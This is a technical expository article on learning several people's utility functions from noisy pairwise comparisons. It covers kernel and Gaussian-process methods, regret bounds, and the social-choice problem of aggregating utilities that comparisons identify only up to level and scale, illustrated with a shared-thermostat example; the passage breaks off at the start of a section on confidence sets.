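# Learning Several Agents' Utility Functions from Preference Queries: Kernel Methods, Confidence Sets and Regret Bounds

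## The problem and the mathematics it uses

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that estimates what people want from the comparisons and choices they make. In the group version, a learner (in practice a computer program) has to choose one option for several people without knowing how much any of them values it. The learner repeatedly asks them which of two options they prefer. The answers are noisy, every question takes somebody's time, and the learner usually has to keep choosing for the group while it is still asking.

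Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, work from comparisons alone instead of asking for ratings, because people can easily compare two things but are bad at judging absolute magnitudes. They list visual design, the gait of walking robots and the thermal comfort of buildings as uses.

### Agents, options and answers

The people are the *agents*, numbered 1 to $n$. An *option* is a point $x$ in a set $X$ that is closed, bounded and continuous, so the learner can never ask about every option. Agent $i$ has a *utility function* $u_i$ that gives each option a number, larger for options the agent likes better. In round $t$ the learner picks two options, $x_t$ and $x'_t$, and asks one or more agents the *query* "do you prefer $x_t$ to $x'_t$?" Each replies yes or no. The learner then updates its estimates of $u_1, \dots, u_n$ and uses them to pick the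 next pair.

Take three colleagues, Ana, Ben and Chloe, who share an office with one thermostat. The options are the temperatures from 18 to 26 °C. Ana is happiest at 20 °C, Ben at 22 °C and Chloe at 25 °C, and each one's utility falls away from the favourite temperature $c_i$ along the same bell-shaped curve:

$$u_i(x) = 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c_i)^2}{8}\right).$$

Ana's utility is 2 at 20 °C, 1.21 at 22 °C and 0.27 at 24 °C. The learner is not given these values. Even if it had all three people's utilities, the best temperature for the group would depend on the *aggregation rule*, which combines their utilities for an option into one number. The average utility peaks at about 21.6 °C. The minimum, which is the utility of whoever likes the temperature least, peaks at 22.5 °C, where Ana and Chloe each get 0.92.

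Ana will not always answer in line with her utilities. The *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that an agent prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability

$$P(x \succ x') = \sigma\big(u(x)-u(x')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\sigma$, the logistic function, rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at $z=0$. For Ana, $u(20)-u(22) = 2 - 1.213 = 0.787$, and $\sigma(0.787) = 0.687$. She picks 22 °C over her favourite temperature almost one time in three. A learner that did nothing but repeat this one question would need about 25 answers before the share for 20 °C stood two standard errors clear of a half. Only the difference of two utilities enters the formula, so the answers carry no trace of a constant added to $u$.

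Twenty-five answers is a lot for one pair, and there are infinitely many pairs, so the learner has to use an answer about one temperature to learn about others.

### Kernels and the norm bound

A *kernel* is a symmetric function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two options are. It has to be positive semidefinite: for any finite list of options, the matrix of their pairwise similarities has no negative eigenvalue. The usual example is the squared-exponential kernel,

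$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

with a length-scale $\ell$ that sets how quickly similarity fades. With $\ell = 2$ °C, $k(20,22)=e^{-1/2}=0.607$, $k(20,24)=0.135$ and $k(20,26)=0.011$. If the learner starts from an estimate of zero everywhere, and its first evidence raises the estimate of $u(20)$ by one unit, the estimate of $u(22)$ goes up by 0.607 and that of $u(26)$ hardly at all.

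A kernel $k$ also generates a space of functions, called its *reproducing-kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS). This space contains all weighted sums of kernel bumps, $f(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j k(x,x_j)$, with squared norm $\|f\|^2=\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\alpha_j k(x_i,x_j)$, and the limits of such sums. It is named after the reproducing property, $\langle f, k(\cdot,x)\rangle = f(x)$, which means that the inner product of $f$ with the bump centred at $x$ is the value of $f$ at $x$. Ana's utility is twice the bump centred at 20 °C, so its norm is 2. Ben's and Chloe's utilities also have norm 2.

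The norm is larger for functions that change abruptly than for smooth ones. Among functions that equal $+1$ at 20 °C and $-1$ at 26 °C, the smallest possible norm is 1.42. If the two temperatures are 21 and 22 °C instead, the smallest norm is 4.13. A learner that assumes a norm of at most 2 therefore excludes agents whose liking falls from $+1$ to $-1$ within one degree, but not agents whose liking falls as much over six degrees.

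The theory almost always makes an assumption of this kind: $\|u\|\le B$ for a number $B$, the *norm bound*, together with $k(x,x)\le 1$. The two assumptions confine every value of $u$ to the interval $[-B,B]$, by the reproducing property and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

$$|u(x)| = |\langle u, k(\cdot,x)\rangle| \le \|u\|\,\|k(\cdot,x)\| = \|u\|\sqrt{k(x,x)} \le B.$$

The same step, applied to a difference of two bumps, gives $|u(x)-u(x')| \le B\sqrt{k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')}$. With $B=2$ and the thermostat kernel, the utilities of any two temperatures differ by at most $2\sqrt2 \approx 2.83$. Since $\sigma(2.83)=0.944$, no colleague answers any question the same way more than about 94% of the time. So $B$ limits both how reliable the agents can be and how sharply their preferences can change. In practice the learner doesn't know $B$. Xu and colleagues suggest starting with a guess and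 doubling it whenever the answers look too unlikely under every function the guess allows.

### A fixed function or a random one

There is a second way to use the same kernel. A *Gaussian process* is a random function whose values at any finite list of options are jointly normal; here its mean is zero and the covariance of $u(x)$ and $u(x')$ is $k(x,x')$. The learner treats $u$ as one draw from this process and updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose for the moment that agents could report numbers, $y_s = u(x_s) + \text{noise}$, with normal noise of variance $\lambda$. After $t$ reports the posterior (the distribution of $u$ given the data) is again a Gaussian process, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, point to its simple formulas as a major advantage of the approach:

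$$\mu_t(x) = \mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}_t, \qquad s_t^2(x) = k(x,x)-\mathbf{k}_t(x)^\top (K_t+\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_t(x).$$

Here $\mathbf{y}_t$ lists the reports, $K_t$ is the matrix of similarities among the options reported on, and $\mathbf{k}_t(x)$ lists their similarities to $x$. If Ana reports 1.0 at 20 °C and $\lambda=0.25$, the posterior mean there is $1/1.25=0.80$ and the standard deviation is 0.45. At 22 °C the mean is $0.607/1.25=0.49$ and the standard deviation is 0.84, down from 1 before the report. At 26 °C the report barely changes the mean or the standard deviation.

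The mean $\mu_t$ can be derived without assuming that the function is a random draw. As Flynn and Reeb (2024) note in *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression*, it equals the kernel ridge estimate, which is the function that minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared RKHS norm. The calculation is the same under both views, but the possible guarantees differ.

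A Bayesian guarantee averages over draws of the function. If a method succeeds "with probability 95%" in this sense, it succeeds for 95% of pairs of a random colleague and a random run of noise, but it may still fail often for Ana. A frequentist guarantee treats $u$ as a fixed function with norm at most $B$, so the only randomness is in the noise and possibly the method itself. The guarantee then holds for every function within the norm bound, including Ana's and Ben's. Neither guarantee implies the other. Srinivas and colleagues recall that a draw from the process has infinite RKHS norm with probability one. The random functions are rougher than any member of the RKHS, so a theorem about one class does not apply to the other.

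For a named group of people, the frequentist guarantee seems more useful, since the group wants a decision that suits its own members rather than a hypothetical population. It is also harder to obtain. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) considerably sharpens the Bayesian analysis of a standard algorithm, but its authors do not believe that their argument improves the worst case over a fixed RKHS ball. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, take a common middle course. They compute with the Gaussian process, which they describe as only an aid to algorithm design, and prove their theorems for a fixed function.

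### Why comparisons have no such formula

The formulas for $\mu_t$ and $s_t$ depend on normal noise. With a normal prior and a normal likelihood, both logarithms are quadratic in the values of $u$, so their sum is quadratic and the posterior is normal. A Bradley–Terry answer instead contributes the term $\log\sigma(u(x)-u(x'))$, which is nearly flat when $u(x)$ is far above $u(x')$ and nearly linear when it is far below. The sum is then no longer quadratic, and the posterior belongs to no standard family.

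Suppose the learner's prior for the difference $u(20)-u(22)$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.89. After Ana says she prefers 20 °C, the posterior density is proportional to the prior density times an increasing logistic function, which makes it skewed. Numerical integration gives a posterior mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.82, so one comparison reduces the standard deviation by about 7%. Integrating over one variable is easy, but with $t$ different pairs the integral can have $t$ dimensions, and the learner has to approximate the posterior or sample from it.

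Convex optimisation can still find the *peak* of the posterior, which is unique because each term $\log\sigma(\cdot)$ is concave. But there is no ready-made measure of how far the true function may lie from the peak. Xu and colleagues do compute a quantity with the same form as $s_t$ for pairs of options, but they warn that it is not a posterior standard deviation. They build their set of plausible functions from the likelihood.

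### Regret

The *cumulative regret* of a learner is the total utility lost by choosing $x_t$ instead of the best option $x^*$ in each round:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u(x^*)-u(x_t)\big).$$

For a group, the aggregated utility replaces $u$. Suppose the learner serves Ana alone and sets the thermostat to 22 °C for ten days, 21 °C for the next ten, and 20 °C from then on. It loses 0.787 a day at 22 °C, 0.235 a day at 21 °C and nothing at 20 °C, for a total of 10.2. After 100 days the average loss is 0.10 a day, and it keeps shrinking. A method has *no regret* if $R_T/T \to 0$. Despite the name, the total may grow without limit, provided that it grows more slowly than $T$.

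*Simple regret* is the gap $u(x^*)-u(\hat x)$ for the one option $\hat x$ that the learner recommends at the end. It is the right measure if the colleagues only want a good final setting and do not mind being cold during the trial. The best option tried in $T$ rounds is at least as good as the average one, so its gap is at most $R_T/T$, where $R_T$ is the cumulative regret. Numerical reports give the learner a fair idea of which option that was, but comparisons do not, so choosing what to recommend from comparisons requires a separate argument.

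### How rich is the space of functions?

Every regret bound contains some measure of how much there is to learn. Two measures recur.

The *maximum information gain* $\gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ noisy numerical observations could reveal about a function drawn from the Gaussian process:

$$\gamma_T = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_T}\ \tfrac12\log\det\!\big(I+\lambda^{-1}K_T\big).$$

(Some papers leave out the factor of one half.) With $\lambda = 0.25$, one report on the thermostat gives an information gain of $\tfrac12\ln 5 = 0.80$. A second report at the same temperature brings the total to 1.10, and one two degrees away brings it to 1.48. Two reports from opposite ends of the scale give 1.61, which is $\gamma_2$. Information about similar options overlaps, so $\gamma_T$ grows more slowly than $T$, at a rate that depends on the kernel. *Maximum effective dimension and information gain* (2026) derives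 the sharp rates. For the squared-exponential kernel in $d$ dimensions, $\gamma_T$ grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}/(\log\log T)^d$. For the Matérn kernels, a family whose functions get rougher as $\nu$ gets smaller, it grows like $T^{d/(2\nu+d)}$.

The *covering number* $N(\varepsilon)$ is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the ball $\|u\|\le B$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them at every option. If Ana's utility had to be a constant between $-2$ and 2, twenty constants spaced 0.2 apart would cover the possibilities to within 0.1. If it depended on $m$ free coefficients, the number would grow roughly like $(B/\varepsilon)^m$, so $\log N$ behaves like a dimension. Proofs can bound the probability that any of finitely many bad events happens by adding up their probabilities, but an RKHS ball contains infinitely many functions. The proof therefore treats the finite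 cover first, then adds an error of order $\varepsilon$ per round to account for the distance between each function and the nearest one in the cover. Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 1/T$, which keeps the total added error bounded.

### The yardstick: numerical feedback

Srinivas and colleagues proved the first regret bounds of this kind that grow more slowly than $T$, for a learner who receives a noisy number after each choice. Their algorithm, GP-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), chooses

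$$x_t = \arg\max_{x\in X}\ \mu_{t-1}(x)+\beta_t\, s_{t-1}(x),$$

which favours options that look good and options about which little is known. After Ana's one report of 1.0 at 20 °C, and with $\beta_t=2$ for illustration, the score is 1.69 at 20 °C, 2.01 at 26 °C and highest, at 2.19, around 22.5 °C. The learner tries 22.5 °C next: far enough from 20 °C to be uncertain, near enough to share some of its promise.

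Chowdhury and Gopalan gave the analysis its usual modern form, and it runs in four steps.

1. Show that with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every option and in every round, $|\mu_{t-1}(x)-u(x)|\le\beta_t\, s_{t-1}(x)$, where
$$\beta_t = B+R\sqrt{2\big(\gamma_{t-1}+1+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}$$
and $R$ is the scale of the noise. The error has two parts. Shrinking the estimate towards zero costs at most $\|u\|\,s_{t-1}(x)$, hence the $B$. The accumulated noise supplies the square root. The options depend on earlier noise, so ordinary averaging arguments fail, and the proof uses an inequality for martingales, sums whose next term has mean zero given the past.

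2. The chosen option had the highest score, and the score of $x^*$ was at least $u(x^*)$. So $u(x^*) \le \mu_{t-1}(x_t)+\beta_t s_{t-1}(x_t) \le u(x_t)+2\beta_t s_{t-1}(x_t)$, and the loss in round $t$ is at most $2\beta_t s_{t-1}(x_t)$. A large loss can happen only where the learner was uncertain.

3. Uncertainty runs out. The information gained equals $\tfrac12\sum_t\log(1+\lambda^{-1}s_{t-1}^2(x_t))$, and from this it follows that $\sum_t s_{t-1}^2(x_t)\le C\gamma_T$ with $C=2/\log(1+\lambda^{-1})$. For $\lambda=0.25$, $C$ is 1.24.

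4. By Cauchy–Schwarz, $\sum_t s_{t-1}(x_t)\le\sqrt{TC\gamma_T}$. Since $\beta_t$ never decreases,
$$R_T\le 2\beta_T\sqrt{C\,T\gamma_T} = O\big(\sqrt{T}\,(B\sqrt{\gamma_T}+\gamma_T)\big).$$

The constants in these widths may be larger than necessary. The original frequentist width of Srinivas and colleagues contains the term $300\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$ under a square root. At $t=10$, $\gamma=2$, $B=2$, $R=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 299, compared with 5.5 for the later formula, although the norm bound alone implies that no utility exceeds 2. Before any data arrive, even the later formula gives a wider interval than the norm bound. Simulations also suggest that the widths are cautious. In the Bayesian case, Srinivas and colleagues got better results after dividing their recommended $\beta_t$ (the square of the multiplier used here) by five. Flynn and Reeb keep the norm bound as a separate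 constraint, prove that the resulting intervals are always tighter than those of Chowdhury and Gopalan, and report that the same algorithm performs much better with them.

One factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ comes from the sum of uncertainties and a second from the width $\beta_T$. Vakili, Scarlett and Javidi (2021), in *Open Problem*, pointed out that a bound of order $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ can be useless, because for a Matérn kernel it grows more slowly than $T$ only if $\nu>d/2$. The rate matters more than the constants, so the table gives only orders of growth, for one-dimensional options such as temperatures.

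| Kernel | $\gamma_T$ | GP-UCB bound, $\gamma_T\sqrt T$ | Best known rate, $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\log T$ | $\sqrt T\log T$ | $\sqrt{T\log T}$ |
| Squared-exponential | $(\log T)^2/\log\log T$ | $\sqrt T(\log T)^2/\log\log T$ | $\sqrt T\log T/\sqrt{\log\log T}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=5/2$ | $T^{1/6}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{7/12}$ |
| Matérn, $\nu=1/2$ | $T^{1/2}$ | $T$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

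Other algorithms match the last column up to logarithmic factors, mostly by collecting data in batches so that the choice of options does not depend on the noise in the reports used to judge them. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General $\widetilde{\Omega}(\sqrt{T\gamma_T})$ Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, prove that no algorithm can do much better. For every non-constant continuous kernel on a closed and bounded set, any method has expected regret of order at least $\sqrt{T\gamma_T/\log T}$ on some function in the ball. For simple regret, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) obtains the corresponding rate, $\sqrt{\gamma_T/T}$ up to logarithmic factors, with a modified upper-confidence rule.

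It is less clear whether plain GP-UCB has a better regret bound than $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. Vakili and colleagues expected that a sharper proof would remove the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ from the confidence width. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression*, show that this cannot work for all kernels. They construct a kernel on a two-dimensional set, and an adaptive way of choosing options, for which the error at a point fixed in advance is of order $B+R\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ posterior standard deviations with probability at least 6/11. This rules out one way of proving a better regret bound, but it does not settle the regret of GP-UCB itself or the right width for the Matérn and squared-exponential kernels. The question matters little for the thermostat, because with a squared-exponential kernel the extra $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ grows only about as fast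 as $\log T$.

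## What comparisons reveal about several people's utilities

A learner can run the Bradley–Terry model backwards. If it knew exactly how often an agent prefers $x$ to $x'$, it could recover the utility difference:

$$u(x)-u(x') = \ln\frac{P(x\succ x')}{1-P(x\succ x')}.$$

We can recover the utility difference of 0.79 from Ana's 68.7% probability of choosing 20 °C over 22 °C. Repeating this for every pair gives the shape of her utility curve but not its height, because adding a constant to all her utilities leaves the differences unchanged. The unknown constant doesn't matter for one agent, since it changes neither the best option nor the regret, but with $n$ agents there are $n$ unknown constants, and some ways of combining utilities depend on them.

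### Three aggregation rules and a shift

The average rule, $\frac1n\sum_i u_i(x)$, ranks options exactly as the sum does. Between it and the minimum rule, $\min_i u_i(x)$, lies the *generalised Gini rule*. It sorts the utilities at $x$ from worst-off to best-off, $u_{(1)}(x)\le\dots\le u_{(n)}(x)$, and takes a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{k=1}^n w_k\,u_{(k)}(x),\qquad w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_n\ge 0 .$$

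The weights are assigned by rank, so whoever is worst off at $x$ gets $w_1$. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (Adachi, Chau and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with one parameter, in which $w_k$ is proportional to $\rho^{k-1}$ and the weights add up to one. Setting $\rho=1$ gives the average, and letting $\rho$ shrink towards 0 gives the minimum. A facilitator, who runs the vote, chooses $\rho$.

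Suppose agent 1 has utilities 2 and 1 for two options $x$ and $y$, and agent 2 has utilities 0 and 0.8. Agent 1 then picks $x$ with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and agent 2 picks $y$ with probability $\sigma(0.8)=0.69$. The minimum utility is 0 at $x$ and 0.8 at $y$, so the minimum rule chooses $y$. Adding 2 to both of agent 2's utilities makes them 2 and 2.8 and leaves both answer probabilities unchanged. But the minimum is now 2 at $x$ and 1 at $y$, so the rule chooses $x$. The sum favours $x$ in both cases, by 2 to 1.8 before the change and 4 to 3.8 after it.

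Like the minimum, the Gini rule can change its choice when utilities are shifted, unless it is close to the average. In the original example it chooses $y$ for every $\rho$ below 0.8, and after the shift it chooses $x$ for every $\rho$. When $\rho$ is below 0.8, a learner with unlimited answers from both agents still would not know which choice is right.

### Why the sum survives

*Social welfare functionals and interpersonal comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2002) surveys Amartya Sen's approach to social choice, which starts by identifying the changes to the utility numbers that carry no information. A rule that combines the agents' utilities should rank the options the same way before and after any such change. Bradley–Terry answers determine each agent's utilities only up to an added constant, so adding a different constant to each agent's utilities should not change the ranking.

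Few rules for ranking a group's options give the same ranking after a different constant is added to each agent's utilities. Suppose the group's ranking of two options depends only on the agents' utilities at those options, is complete and transitive, treats the agents alike, and puts $x$ above $y$ whenever every agent does. If adding such constants also never changes the ranking, it must rank options by the sum of the agents' utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers credit the short proof to Milnor.

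Take two options with utilities $(2,0)$ and $(1.2,0.8)$, which have the same sum. Since the agents count alike, we can sort each pair in increasing order to get $(0,2)$ and $(0.8,1.2)$. The ranking also ignores shifts in each agent's utility level, so we can subtract the smaller entry in each position (0 in the first, 1.2 in the second) from both pairs, which leaves $(0,0.8)$ and $(0.8,0)$. Sorting again makes the two pairs identical, so the original options are tied. With $n$ agents, at most $n$ rounds of sorting and subtracting reduce any two options with equal sums to zeros.

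When the sums are unequal, the argument needs one more step. In the two-agent example, $x$ has the larger sum, by 0.2. Lowering both agents' utilities at $x$ by 0.1 gives $(1.9,-0.1)$, which has the same sum as $y$ and so ties with it. Both agents are better off at $x$ than at this lowered version, so $x$ beats $y$.

If the rule may treat agents differently, sums with fixed unequal weights are also possible. Dropping the condition on pairs allows other rules too. For example, the learner could measure each agent's utility from that agent's favourite option and then minimise the largest shortfall. Constants added to the agents' utilities don't affect this rule, but its ranking of two options can change when somebody adds a third. D'Aspremont and Gevers point out that the condition on pairs is controversial, so the theorem doesn't establish that the sum is the right rule. It does show that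 the minimum rule needs information that comparisons cannot provide.

### The noise sets the unit

The sum of learned utilities also depends on how noisily each agent answers. Suppose agent $i$ has true utility $v_i$ and noise scale $s_i$, and prefers $x$ to $x'$ with probability $\sigma\big((v_i(x)-v_i(x'))/s_i\big)$. The answers then determine only the ratio $v_i/s_i$. The Bradley–Terry model sets $s_i=1$ for everyone, so the learner treats this ratio as the utility. An agent whose log-odds are twice as large therefore counts twice as much in the sum, even if the only difference is that it answers with half the noise.

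If agent 2 becomes twice as consistent in this sense, picking $y$ 83% of the time instead of 69%, its utilities become 0 and 1.6, and the sum favours $y$ by 2.6 to 2. The sum already favours $y$ once agent 2 picks it more than 73% of the time. When two agents disagree about two options, the sum rule picks the option preferred by the agent who answers more consistently. A group may not want this, because agent 2's consistency may mean that it cares more, or only that it read the question more carefully.

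| Rule | What has to be comparable between agents | Original utilities | Agent 2 plus 2 | Agent 2 doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| Average | Differences | $x$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Gini, $\rho=0.5$ | Levels and differences | $y$ | $x$ | $y$ |
| Minimum | Levels | $y$ | $x$ | $y$ |

The minimum and Gini rules happen to keep $y$ in the last column, but rescaling one agent can change their choice in other examples.

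If the unit of each agent's utility is as arbitrary as its level, no rule meets the conditions of Milnor's proof. Suppose three options have utilities $(0,0)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(2,-0.5)$. Swapping the agents and shifting their levels reverses the comparison of the first two options, so a rule that treats agents alike must rank them equally. Stretching agent 1's scale and shrinking agent 2's turns the second option into the third without changing the first, so the first and third are also tied. The second and third must then be tied, although both agents prefer the third. This is a small result related to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which starts from rankings alone.

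One response is to rescale each agent's utility to run from 0 at the worst option to 1 at the best, then add the rescaled utilities. D'Aspremont and Gevers call this relative utilitarianism. Rescaling removes the level and unit of each utility function, but it makes the agents' weights depend on which options are listed. With temperatures from 18 to 26 °C, a unit of Ben's utility counts 1.14 times as much as a unit of Ana's. If the colleagues drop the settings below 20 °C and above 25 °C, which nobody would have chosen anyway, the ratio rises to 1.42.

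It may also be enough to know the units roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, objected that economists had considered only full comparability or none, and developed a continuum of assumptions in between. With no comparisons between people, every temperature from 20 to 25 °C is equally defensible, because moving from one to another always hurts Ana or Chloe. If the right weights for any two of the colleagues differ by at most a factor of two, the weighted sum peaks somewhere between 20.8 and 24.0 °C, which is too wide a range to be much use. If they differ by at most 25%, the range shrinks to between 21.3 and 22.0 °C, which is probably narrow enough for setting the thermostat. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues more generally that even very weak assumptions can narrow the choice to a relatively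 small set.

### Is noise a reasonable common unit?

The best defence goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who proposed the just perceivable increment of happiness as a unit. Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* uses this unit to argue that utilities can be compared between people. If a person can barely tell two states apart, the difference between them is about as small as a difference can be for that person, so counting everyone's smallest noticeable difference equally has some claim to be impartial. The unit is also measurable. In the Bradley–Terry model, one unit is the difference at which an agent chooses the better option 73% of the time, which an observer can check from the agent's choices alone.

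The argument works for noise that comes from the limits of what people can feel. Much of the noise in a survey or an app has other causes, such as haste, unfamiliar questions or a badly placed button. If Chloe answers on a small phone screen while walking to a meeting, her estimated utilities shrink, and so does her influence on the temperature, though she is just as cold as before. Another problem is that Edgeworth's unit measures happiness, whereas the answers compare options. A person may struggle to say which of two temperatures is better and yet suffer a good deal at both.

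Calibrating the agents on questions meant to have the same stakes for everybody, such as choices between sums of money, would still require comparing utilities between people, because a pound is not worth the same to everybody. Noise seems acceptable as a default unit when the agents answer the same kind of question under the same conditions, but hard to justify otherwise.

### Does the norm bound fix the level?

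A constant added to a function generally changes its norm, so perhaps the norm bound supplies the level that the answers leave out. For the squared-exponential kernel there is an exact result that points this way. Minh (2012), in *Further properties of Gaussian Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, generalises a description of the kernel's space that Steinwart, Hush and Scovel had published in 2006. In one dimension, the function

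$$\exp\!\left(-\mu\,\frac{(x-c)^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

belongs to the space only if $0<\mu<2$, and its squared norm is then $1/\sqrt{\mu(2-\mu)}$. As $\mu$ approaches 0 the bump flattens out and its norm grows without limit. At $\mu=0$ it is a constant, and it is no longer in the space. *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends the exclusion of nonzero constants to a much larger class of kernels.

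Taken literally, this does identify the level. If $u$ is in the space, then $u+a$ is not, for any nonzero $a$, so a learner given every exact answer probability could single out the one curve in the space. But that level would have little to do with the agents. The functions in this space all fade to zero far outside the range of options, so using the kernel amounts to assuming that Ana, Ben and Chloe are equally well off at 1,000 °C and measuring their comfort at 22 °C relative to that.

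Finitely many answers cannot determine even this level. *A Kernelization-Based Approach to Nonparametric Binary Choice Models* (2024) restates the result that, on a closed and bounded set, functions in the squared-exponential space can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely, including the constants. In the thermostat example, the sum of three bumps centred at 18, 22 and 26 °C, with weights 0.897, 0.757 and 0.897, stays within about 4% of 1 over the whole range and has a norm of only 1.60.

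Subtracting 1.5 times this function from Ana's utility lowers the utility's norm from 2 to 1.91, so the new curve also satisfies $B=2$. No answer probability changes by more than 1.6 percentage points. The question that best distinguishes the two curves compares 18.9 °C with 21.1 °C, and the learner would need about 4,000 answers to it to separate them by two standard errors. Yet the minimum rule's choice for the group moves from 22.5 to 21.0 °C.

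In practice, a kernel method fills in the level that comparisons leave open. If the learner knows only that an agent's utilities at $x$ and $y$ differ by $d$, the function of smallest norm with that difference has the values $d/2$ and $-d/2$. For the two-agent example, this gives $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(-0.4,0.4)$. The minimum is then $-0.4$ at $x$ and $-0.5$ at $y$, so the minimum rule chooses $x$, whereas it chose $y$ with the original utilities. The learner gets the group's choice wrong despite knowing every difference exactly, because minimizing the norm centers each agent's utilities on zero.

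A different kernel gives a different convention. *Compressed Empirical Measures (in finite dimensions)* (2022) describes how to add the constants to a space that lacks them by replacing $k(x,x')$ with $k(x,x')+1$. This does not change $k(x,x)+k(x',x')-2k(x,x')$, which limits how far the utilities of $x$ and $x'$ can differ under the norm bound. On a bounded interval, the spaces of Matérn kernels already contain the constants, so these kernels need no such change. For $\nu=1/2$ and $\ell=2$ °C, the constant 1 on the thermostat's range has norm 1.73, close to the 1.60 of the three bumps.

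Giving every agent the same bound does not make their utilities comparable either. In the two-agent example, all the numbers lie between $-3$ and 3 both before and after the shift, so a shared bound of 3 does not rule out the shift. Adachi and colleagues call private and public utilities "comparable" because both lie in the same interval, but they are comparing utilities with and without social influence, not the utilities of different people.

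A group using the minimum rule has to set the level of each agent's utility itself. It might agree that everyone's utility is zero at today's setting, but then the rule would keep that setting if it is anywhere between 20 and 25 °C, because any change would make Ana or Chloe worse off. Asking the agents to rate their comfort on a common scale would solve this, but it would require the absolute judgements that comparisons were meant to avoid. The missing levels are also a problem when bounding the regret of a group that uses the minimum or Gini rule.

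### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi gave a separate argument for weighted sums in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. D'Aspremont and Gevers set out a modern version, with these premises:

- The options include lotteries, so that for any two options the group can also choose a coin toss between them.
- Each agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The main one is independence: if an agent prefers $x$ to $y$, the agent also prefers a lottery that gives $x$ with some probability to the same lottery with $y$ in its place. Such an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility.
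- The group's ranking satisfies the same axioms.
- If every agent is indifferent between two options, so is the group.
- The agents' preferences are independent enough that, for each agent, there are two options between which only that agent is not indifferent.

The premises imply that the group ranks options by $\sum_i\lambda_i u_i(x)$ for some numbers $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_n$, not all zero. By the fourth premise, the group's utility for an option is a function $W$ of the list of the agents' utilities for it. The agents' utilities and the group's are all expected utilities, so a fair coin toss between two options averages both their lists and their $W$ values. $W$ must therefore be a linear function plus a constant.

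The premises do not guarantee positive weights, which require the group to respond to unanimous preferences as well as unanimous indifference. Equal weights require further conditions that link the group's rankings for different sets of utility functions and treat the agents alike.

The same weights apply to every option. They may change if the agents' utility functions change, which is why d'Aspremont and Gevers, following Sen, call the result a representation theorem and not a characterisation of weighted utilitarianism.

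Adachi and colleagues overlook this. They cite Harsanyi for the claim that only positive linear combinations satisfy the rationality axioms, and they count the minimum as one of them. They write it as $\min_i u_i(x)=\sum_i w_i(x)u_i(x)$, where $w_i(x)$ is 1 for the worst-off agent and 0 for the others. But these weights vary with the option. In the thermostat example, all the weight is on Chloe below 22.5 °C and on Ana above it. If weights could vary like this, the maximum and the median would also be positive linear combinations, because any number between the smallest and the largest utility is some weighted average of the two.

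The minimum rule also violates Harsanyi's premises. If one option has utilities $(1,0)$ and another has $(0,1)$, both have a minimum of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. A fair coin toss between them gives each agent an expected utility of 0.5, so the rule ranks the toss strictly above either option, which violates independence. The generalised Gini rule also violates independence whenever $\rho<1$. The learner can still try to maximise such a rule, but Harsanyi's theorem does not justify it.

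Some people think the minimum rule ranks the coin toss correctly. Peter Diamond's objection to the weighted sum, which d'Aspremont and Gevers develop at length, is that tossing a coin between two identical people for an indivisible benefit is fairer than giving it directly to one of them. A sum with equal weights is indifferent between the two. Anyone who shares Diamond's intuition should reject the premise that the group's ranking satisfies independence, and without that premise the theorem gives no reason to prefer the sum.

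Even if we accept all the premises, Harsanyi's utilities need not match the learner's. Harsanyi's $u_i$ come from choices between lotteries, while the Bradley–Terry $u_i$ come from how consistently an agent chooses between sure options. Ana's answers about fixed temperatures don't show whether she would accept a coin toss between 18 and 22 °C in place of a certain 19 °C. Choices between lotteries also don't fix each agent's unit of utility, so the theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be. D'Aspremont and Gevers note that two people with identical preferences can get unequal influence merely because someone wrote their utilities on different scales. A learner that adds up Bradley–Terry utilities with equal weights relies on the noise in each agent's answers to set those scales.

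## Confidence sets for one agent's utility function

A learner can calculate how well any candidate utility function fits an agent's answers to comparison queries, even though the answers don't directly give a standard deviation for the learner's estimate. A *confidence set* contains the functions that fit well enough. The difficulty is proving that the agent's true utility function $u$ is in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the learner uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next.

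### The likelihood-ratio set

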